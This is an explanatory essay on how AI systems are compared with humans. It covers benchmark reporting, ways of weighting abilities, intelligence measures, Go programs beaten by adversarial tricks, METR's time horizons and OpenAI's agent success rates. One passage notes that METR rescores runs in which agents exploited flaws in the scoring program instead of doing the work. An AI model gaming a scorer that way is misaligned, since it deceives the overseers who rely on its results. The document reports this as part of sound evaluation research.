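The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that critics are much less sceptical of human abilities than of machine ones. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses his term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Collins's ideal physician is an example. Millière and Rathkopf also object to treating any nonhuman method as a sign of incompetence, since a model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general procedure can still add. Ying and colleagues similarly distinguish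 "human-level" from "human-like" systems, since a system may match people's accuracy while making quite different mistakes. How dangerous a system is usually depends more on its level of ability than on how closely it resembles people, although unfamiliar mistakes are harder for a supervisor to anticipate.

This reply is right about failures. A success under good controls shows that a system can do something, whereas a failure shows only that this particular set-up didn't bring the ability out. A claim that a system can't do something dangerous therefore needs a record of how testers tried to elicit the ability, including the prompts, tools and budgets they used and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. The reply can be taken too far, because someone can always imagine a better harness. If several competent teams have tried hard and the score has stayed flat, the burden of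 proof shifts to whoever says the ability is there.

### Reporting a comparison

A good report lets readers see most of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people set the baseline, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. It also asks for the statistics behind the human score, the resources people could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why and give another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked model reports from three leading developers against the standard. The reports were published in spring 2025, before the standard came out. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details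 appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Even a short claim can carry most of what a reader needs. For an imaginary model that scores 85% on ARC-AGI-2, "AI beats humans at reasoning" might become:

The September version of Model M scored 85%, give or take 6 points, on the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using the standard harness at $10 per task. In the benchmark's human study, paid members of the public solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. At least two people solved each task, because the makers had dropped any task that fewer than two people solved.

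## Deciding whether a system is stronger overall

The claim that AI is "stronger than humans" usually means that a system is stronger overall, not just on one test. This is easy to judge when one side is at least as good at everything and better at something, which mathematicians call dominance, because the ranking is then the same however much each ability matters. More often, each side is better at some things, and the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets.

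Suppose a system and a person take tests of writing code, recalling facts and coping with the unexpected.

| | Code | Facts | The unexpected | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Person | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system or the person is stronger, because the result depends on how they weight the scores. Equal weights give a tie, while one of the other two sets of weights favors the system and the other favors the person. The system wins if coping with the unexpected gets less than about 31% of the weight, however the rest is divided, and the person wins if it gets more than about 35%.

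Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the scores depend on how hard each test is. Suppose the tester uses easier questions on the unexpected, and the system's score rises from 0.30 to 0.60 while the person's rises from 0.85 to 0.95. With equal weights the system now leads by 0.82 to 0.75, although neither's abilities have changed.

Averaging the scores also means assuming that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. This fails for a job that needs all three abilities in turn, where one failure ends the attempt. If the scores are chances of success and the steps are independent, the system finishes 26% of the time and the person 36%, even though they tie on equal weights. If they work together, each doing the steps they are better at, they finish 73% of the time. So a system that isn't stronger than a person overall may still make that person much more effective, which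 a ranking of the two wouldn't show.

### Measures that give one number

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a very general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a formal definition that would fit people and machines alike, and they treated intelligence as the ability to do well across a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

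Here π is the agent being assessed, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are 10 and 13 bits long. The simpler one counts eight times as much. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one gets 8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 7.3 in relative units. An agent that scores 0.8 in both gets 7.2, so it ranks lower even though it does far better in the complex environment.

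Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The principle does seem out of place in a comparison meant to support a claim about danger, because it may help us decide which explanation to believe but not which abilities matter. A hospital's computer network takes far more bits to describe than a game of noughts and crosses, so under this weighting, skill at breaking into the network would hardly affect the score.

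The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, and no procedure can find it in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the measure is computable only asymptotically, so more computation brings an estimate closer to the exact value but never establishes it. No one can therefore calculate an exact score for GPT-6 Astra or for a person.

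François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages this ratio over the tasks:

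generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. If two programs reach the same standard at a new game, one after 50 practice games and the other after five million, the first scores far higher on Chollet's measure.

It is sensible to define intelligence as learning efficiency, but danger also depends on skill. A program that needed a million practice break-ins to master a familiar kind of network is as much of a threat to that network as one that needed ten. Learning efficiency matters once the defenders change something and the program has to adapt.

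Chollet's full formula also relies on program lengths that nobody can compute exactly, so ARC-AGI serves as a practical substitute. Astra needed few moves on ARC-AGI-3, as described earlier, which is the sort of evidence relevant to Chollet's measure. But the move count covers only what happened during the game and leaves out what the system learned or inherited beforehand, which Chollet's denominator also includes.

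*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from decades of human test results. It divides these abilities into ten areas worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

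GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now out of date, but their individual scores show weaknesses that the total can hide. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 points for working memory, and none for storing long-term memories. A system that was perfect at everything else but couldn't retain anything new from one day to the next would score 90%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give that system zero.

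Strong evidence supports the psychological theory in people, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this evidence can't show whether the adapted tests measure the same property in a machine. The theory also doesn't support the choices that the definition's makers added, such as the weights. Because the definition leaves out autonomous agency, even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a system acts on its own.

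The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, needs no theory of human abilities. It combines results from many benchmarks by assuming that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a test with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2, a model of capability 3 should score 73% and a model of capability 4 should score 88%. Epoch AI fits the slopes, difficulties and capabilities together from a large table of results. This lets it compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models link those tests.

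In September 2026 Epoch AI scored Astra at 167 on its capability index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and about 126 for GPT-4. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. The index also compares models only with one another, so a score of 167 doesn't show whether Astra is above or below human level.

Adding people to the index would make its main assumption harder to defend. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, experts average about 70%, while leading models have scored 85% to 88%. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, members of the public did far better than OpenAI's o3. A single capability number for people would have to be lower than the models' numbers to explain the science scores and higher to explain the puzzle scores. Newer models have closed much of the gap on puzzles, which makes the conflict smaller,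 but it took separate tests of particular abilities to discover this.

### The case for a general factor

The weight given to each ability would matter much less if all abilities rose and fell together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor.

Language models show a similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found that scores on the tests were correlated strongly enough to support a general factor. We'd expect this if adding computing power and data improves many abilities at once. This correlation also helps explain why a single index can summarise so many benchmarks.

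A general factor is useful for judging danger. If a new model does much better than its predecessor at mathematics and programming, it will probably be better at finding software flaws too. Testers then have good reason to check for that ability before release, and a developer who says the model has not improved at finding flaws should have to produce evidence.

One factor may not be enough, though. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one did: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. This is compatible with a general factor, since distinct abilities can still tend to improve together.

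The bigger limitation is that a factor describes differences within the group that researchers studied. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed rise together, and age alone predicts all three quite well, but that wouldn't help anyone decide whether a child is more capable than a horse. Similarly, a factor found among language models is good evidence about the next language model but weak evidence about how models compare with people. Even among models, the factor may not last. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that a population of AI models is a volatile reference point because the field moves so fast.

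### Profiles on human scales

A profile reports each ability separately instead of combining them into a single number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a way to build one, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). First, a language model uses written rubrics to rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people think. The levels run from 0, for almost no demand, to 5 and above.

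*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version had 289,944 ratings, covering 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A system's results on the rated questions show roughly how demanding a question can be on each scale before the system starts to fail. The ratings can also help predict whether a system will succeed on a question from a benchmark it has never taken. They also show what a benchmark actually tests, since a "reasoning" test may demand mostly knowledge.

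A level 3 in attention and a level 3 in reasoning need not be equally hard for people, however. Romero and colleagues try to fix this by tying every level to the share of the world's population that could answer such a question. Their formula for difficulty is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would succeed and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has difficulty 3.

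One of their examples comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The question uses the formula n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps a man takes per minute and P is the length of his pace in metres. The pupil has to work out Bernard's walking speed, given that his pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps per minute, so he walks 89.6 metres per minute, or about 5.4 kilometres per hour. Only 19% of the pupils tested got it right.

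If 19% were also the world's success rate, the difficulty would be −log₁₀(0.19) = 0.72. But the world includes small children and adults who have forgotten their algebra, so its rate is probably lower. At 10% the difficulty would be 1.0, and at 5% it would be 1.3. Anyone using these numbers also needs to check which formula produced them, because Romero and colleagues sometimes use L = log_B(√B/p), which adds half a level and would put the 19% question at 1.22.

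To choose the bases, they took questions from five sources. Three are PISA, the school mathematics and science tests in TIMSS, and a public set of reasoning questions called ICAR. The others are a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study and ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 British and American residents had tried. For each ability, they kept the questions on which it was the greatest demand, or tied for greatest, and measured how quickly estimated difficulty rose with the ADeLe level. The results ranged widely. A level-5 question should defeat all but one person in B⁵, which gives these figures:

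| Scale | Fitted base B | People who succeed at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 31.95 | 1 in 33 million |
| Attention | 17.19 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Original assumption for all scales | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 1 in 16 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1 in 3 |

A system at level 4 on every scale would look equally strong in every ability, but level 4 would mean something very different on each scale. The choice of base also affects the difficulty rating of single questions. The question about Bernard's walk rises from 0.72 to 3.0 with the base for quantitative reasoning. Romero and colleagues find that, after calibration, current AI systems stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

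Some of these bases are hard to believe. It seems unlikely that a third of humanity could solve the hardest spatial problems, and Romero and colleagues suggest that the upper levels of that scale need more difficult questions. On the scale for understanding other minds, questions rated as harder came out as easier, which they attribute to having too few examples. Guessing is also a problem, because a quarter of people will get a four-option question right by picking at random. With a base of 10, the difficulty of such a question can't go much above 0.6 unless someone corrects for guessing.

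### Language models as estimators of humanity

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked five language models to estimate p. Each model received the question, the success rate in the group that had answered it, and a description of that group. It had to estimate the success rate for everyone alive, allowing for age, health, schooling and forgetting.

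In a test of the method on a problem with a known answer, language models received the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and estimated the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, their estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 7 points for simply assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup.

On TIMSS, the language models added almost nothing. Their average errors ranged from 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for leaving the subgroup's rate unchanged. The unchanged rates were also better at ordering questions by difficulty, with an average correlation with the true rates of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the best language model. On PISA, the language models' errors were between 9 and 11 points.

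The TIMSS errors also had a pattern. Estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 for a group of countries dominated by the English-speaking world and the West, but at 0.02, no better than chance, for a second group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues present this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. Even so, most of the world's people live outside the countries where the method works, and the purpose of the estimate is to include them.

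Extending the estimate to the whole world is even harder, because there is no measured answer to check it against. The language models' estimates also differ. In the calibration run on TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1 had a reported error of 9 points, while the other four models had errors of 43 to 45. If all of these are distances from the same reference rates, DeepSeek's estimates must differ from the others' by at least 34 points on average. A gap that large can move a question by most of a level or more.

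The idea of the scale is still better than its first calibration, which better data would improve without changing the method. The scale replaces "human level" with a claim someone could check, such as that a system can answer questions only one person in a thousand can. The whole world's population is rarely the right comparison for a question about danger, since it includes infants, but any narrower group fits on the same scale.

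### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trick

Go is a board game in which players surround territory with stones, and its players have long used handicaps to measure differences in strength. The weaker player starts with extra stones, and the number needed for an even contest shows how far apart the two are. In July 2026 the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone handicap and beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, by two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months, and that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with two. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he had called a game against AI without a handicap impossible to win.

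KataGo is better at Go than any person, by a margin that people can measure in handicap stones. Yet it has lost games without a handicap to an opponent that amateurs can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program could query KataGo's neural network without limit during training, and it used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

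The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, not by playing Go well. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Making KataGo search longer helped only partly, and the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts then learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

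KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, but the attacker beats KataGo and amateurs beat the attacker. No ranking from strongest to weakest can fit all these results, even though they come from a single game and there is no need to decide how much different tasks should count. "Stronger" here has to mean stronger against a stated set of opponents.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring trap to its training, and the improved program defended well against the original attacker. But the researchers then trained a new attacker against the December 2023 version, and it won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. The figure fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary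 of the same work. Another attacker won 91% of games at a lower search setting by exploiting a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. After the developer trained KataGo on these attacks too, another version of the ring trap won 56% of games at the highest setting.

The researchers then ran nine rounds in which the attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker still beat it 42% of the time when the defender searched 65,536 positions. That attacker had used about a quarter as much computing as the defender. A separate attacker, trained from an earlier starting point, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

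Their remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. The new program reached roughly the level of the best human players, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games with the same trap. According to KataGo's training log, the project switched to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. The earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that the switch alone has removed the weakness.

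All three defences made attacks harder, and none stopped a determined attacker. Defending against one known trick was easy, but the defences did not generalise. The programs treated each new shape of ring as a new problem, whereas people who understand one ring can easily handle the others.

A company that lets a superhuman system guard its network because the system outperforms human guards on average may be exposed to an intruder who has found a weakness equivalent to the ring. People trying to stop a hostile system might also find such a weakness. But Wang and colleagues could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo and lose as many games as they liked while they searched, and people facing a hostile system might not be able to do either.

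## Measuring AI by the length of human work

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says METR's chart of these horizons helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

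Hours are easier to grasp than points on an index, but they are easy to misread. "Twelve hours" refers to how long the work takes a human, not how long the machine can work by itself or how much of a working day it can take over.

### From timed people to a horizon

In January 2026, METR adopted Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest only require looking up a fact, and the longest would take a person more than a working day. Each task comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it.

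METR pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the completion times from the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times.

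Suppose three people finish a task in 60, 90 and 150 minutes, and a fourth gives up after four hours. The task's length is the cube root of 60 × 90 × 150, or about 93 minutes. The fourth person's time doesn't count. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

METR then tests the AI model. Its staff use a small, separate set of tasks to choose a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. They run the resulting agent six times on each task in the main set, look for runs where it exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore those runs where necessary.

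Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

logit(p) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A higher α means a higher chance of success at every task length. Each doubling of the length lowers the log-odds by β, because the logarithm of t is to base 2. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

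Because some tasks are close variants of one another, METR gives large families of tasks less weight so that one theme doesn't dominate the fit. A model's release date determines where its point goes on the chart but isn't used in the calculation.

### A worked example

In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, using its older suite of 170 tasks. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, reports that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve of success rate against task length.

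An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of ln 4 = 1.386. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings. The log-odds fall by 1.386 over those doublings, so β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by about a third.

A 24-hour task is 1,440 minutes, which is 2.32 doublings longer than 289 minutes. The log-odds are −0.41 × 2.32, or about −0.95, so the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.95), or about 28%. The same calculation works for any other task length.

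| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The bottom rows of the table are extrapolated. The older suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on six of them. The suite's confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Even if β were exactly right, that interval would allow anything from 18% to 48% success on a 24-hour task. The formula also gives Opus 4.5 a 3% chance of completing a year's work, although no task in the suite was close to that long.

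The slope is uncertain too. A forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which put GPT-5's slope, β, at about 0.56. With that slope, Opus 4.5's chance on a 24-hour task would be 21% instead of 28%. The difference between the two slopes may be mostly noise. When Nguyen and Fithian tested how well different curves predicted results held back from the fit, a single slope for all models predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

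Measured progress can depend heavily on the reliability required. The 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27, so a journalist could cite METR to report either a large advance or almost none. The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do, and for some unsupervised work even 80% is low. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

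### Common misreadings

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long it takes the AI. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. An agent with a five-hour horizon might therefore finish a five-hour task in one hour, and the horizon doesn't show that anyone could leave the agent alone for five hours.

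A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs an AI can do. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of anyone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing things whose quality is open to argument. METR has also estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

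A long task is different from many short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The 50% is also an average across tasks, so the success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters to anyone who can try repeatedly. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would solve 97% of the tasks at least once. With GPT-5's actual results, extra attempts can't raise the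 total much above two-thirds. But a defender can't count on the first attempt failing, because GPT-5 needs only one try on a third of the tasks.

The people METR times start each task without prior knowledge of the project. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. This difference is central to the dispute about how far time horizons apply to real work.

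### A trend that depends on the tasks

METR's original chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimates rose from 289 minutes to 320 for Opus 4.5 and from 138 to 214 for GPT-5, but fell from 8.5 to 3.6 for one version of GPT-4. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. But the trend is steeper because the estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

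The choice of starting year matters even more. On the new suite, the doubling time is 196 days for the whole series, which uses the old estimates for the earliest models, and 89 days for models since 2024. A year of growth at the slower rate would make horizons 3.6 times as long, while a year at the faster rate would make them 17 times as long. A forecast that "extends the METR trend" could use either rate.

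METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the doubling time partly depends on which tasks METR happened to have. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January values for these models aren't final.

By then the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, about twice as many as before, but METR had timed people on only five of them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of attempts at tasks lasting from 16 minutes to about an hour. It argues that the model's 98% success rate on the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes therefore adds almost no information. More tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days would help.

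Unless a model fails enough tasks, METR can't place an upper limit on its ability. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been real or a statistical artefact. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For a model in that range, METR's data can show that it is very good at these tasks, but not that it is, for example, twice as good as the last one.

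### Are longer tasks steadily harder?

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The new curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is only slightly harder for AI.

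Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of 3-minute tasks, 45% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 5-hour tasks. If its success rate rises by five percentage points at every length, its 50% horizon moves from 3 minutes to 30. Moving the horizon to 5 hours would then take another 25 points on the 5-hour tasks. The two jumps look the same size on METR's chart because both are tenfold.

Models from the GPT-4 era were near the bottom of the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, was already past it with a horizon of about an hour. Some of the rise over those two years therefore needed less improvement than the chart suggests. Horizons measured in hours don't have this problem, although the shortage of long tasks affects them more. The 27-minute figure in the worked example also falls in the flat stretch, which is another reason to be careful with the slope of 0.41.

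The statisticians find that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, and they say they don't challenge the exponential growth in the horizons. Their flexible curves were better than METR's at predicting results left out of the fit. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time next to every horizon, so that readers can see whether a jump in the horizon crosses a flat part of the curve.

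The human times are another source of error. METR's analysis treats them as exact, though many rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), includes this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes could then be anywhere from 2 hours 19 minutes to 12 hours 16 minutes.

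Counting the people who failed makes the AI models look better, with horizons 28% to 47% longer. In the earlier example, three people finished in 60, 90 and 150 minutes and a fourth gave up after 240. Treating the fourth as having finished at 240 minutes raises the task's length from 93 minutes to 118, so a model that solved it would get credit for a longer task.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the rate of growth doesn't change. The rate would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR's better people attempted the harder tasks, making those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. The available data can't test this. The post is one person's work, and AI wrote most of the code, but the code is public. The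 post also varies only the human times, not the tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 moved by about 20%.

### Tasks that no program can mark

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time of the original chart as four months, which is closer to METR's later figure of 131 days than to the seven months METR first announced.

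The longer tasks should help with the missing upper limit. But if their lengths are estimates, they have the same weakness as most earlier long tasks.

The open-ended tasks call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if a design could meet METR's bar without being one its staff would want to use. Quoting only one of them would give a misleading picture of the models' ability. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

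Models lag on this sort of work partly because of how they are trained. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Such tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so a benchmark made up of them will tend to overstate how good a model is at choosing a research direction, a choice that may take months to prove right or wrong. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

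Even in programming, work that passes the automatic check may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* includes a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real open-source software. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' fixes that passed the tests. On that basis, an agent that scores 80% would produce acceptable fixes for about 40% of the faults. METR's researchers add that better elicitation or human feedback might close some of the gap.

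A time horizon also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. METR studied that separately at Anthropic and concluded that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at the work its own researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company claims that it now has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed.

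OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports how often agents completed tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. So agents can do some long tasks, but they still fail at most of those in the four-to-eight-hour range.

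Success rates also vary by kind of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 35% of requests to launch one. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

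OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The figures overstate progress if researchers learned to hand over only the jobs that agents do well, and understate it if they started handing over more ambitious jobs.

METR's formula can turn the four success rates into rough horizons. The table uses the logarithmic midpoint of each band, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the first and 5 hours 40 minutes for the second.

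| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

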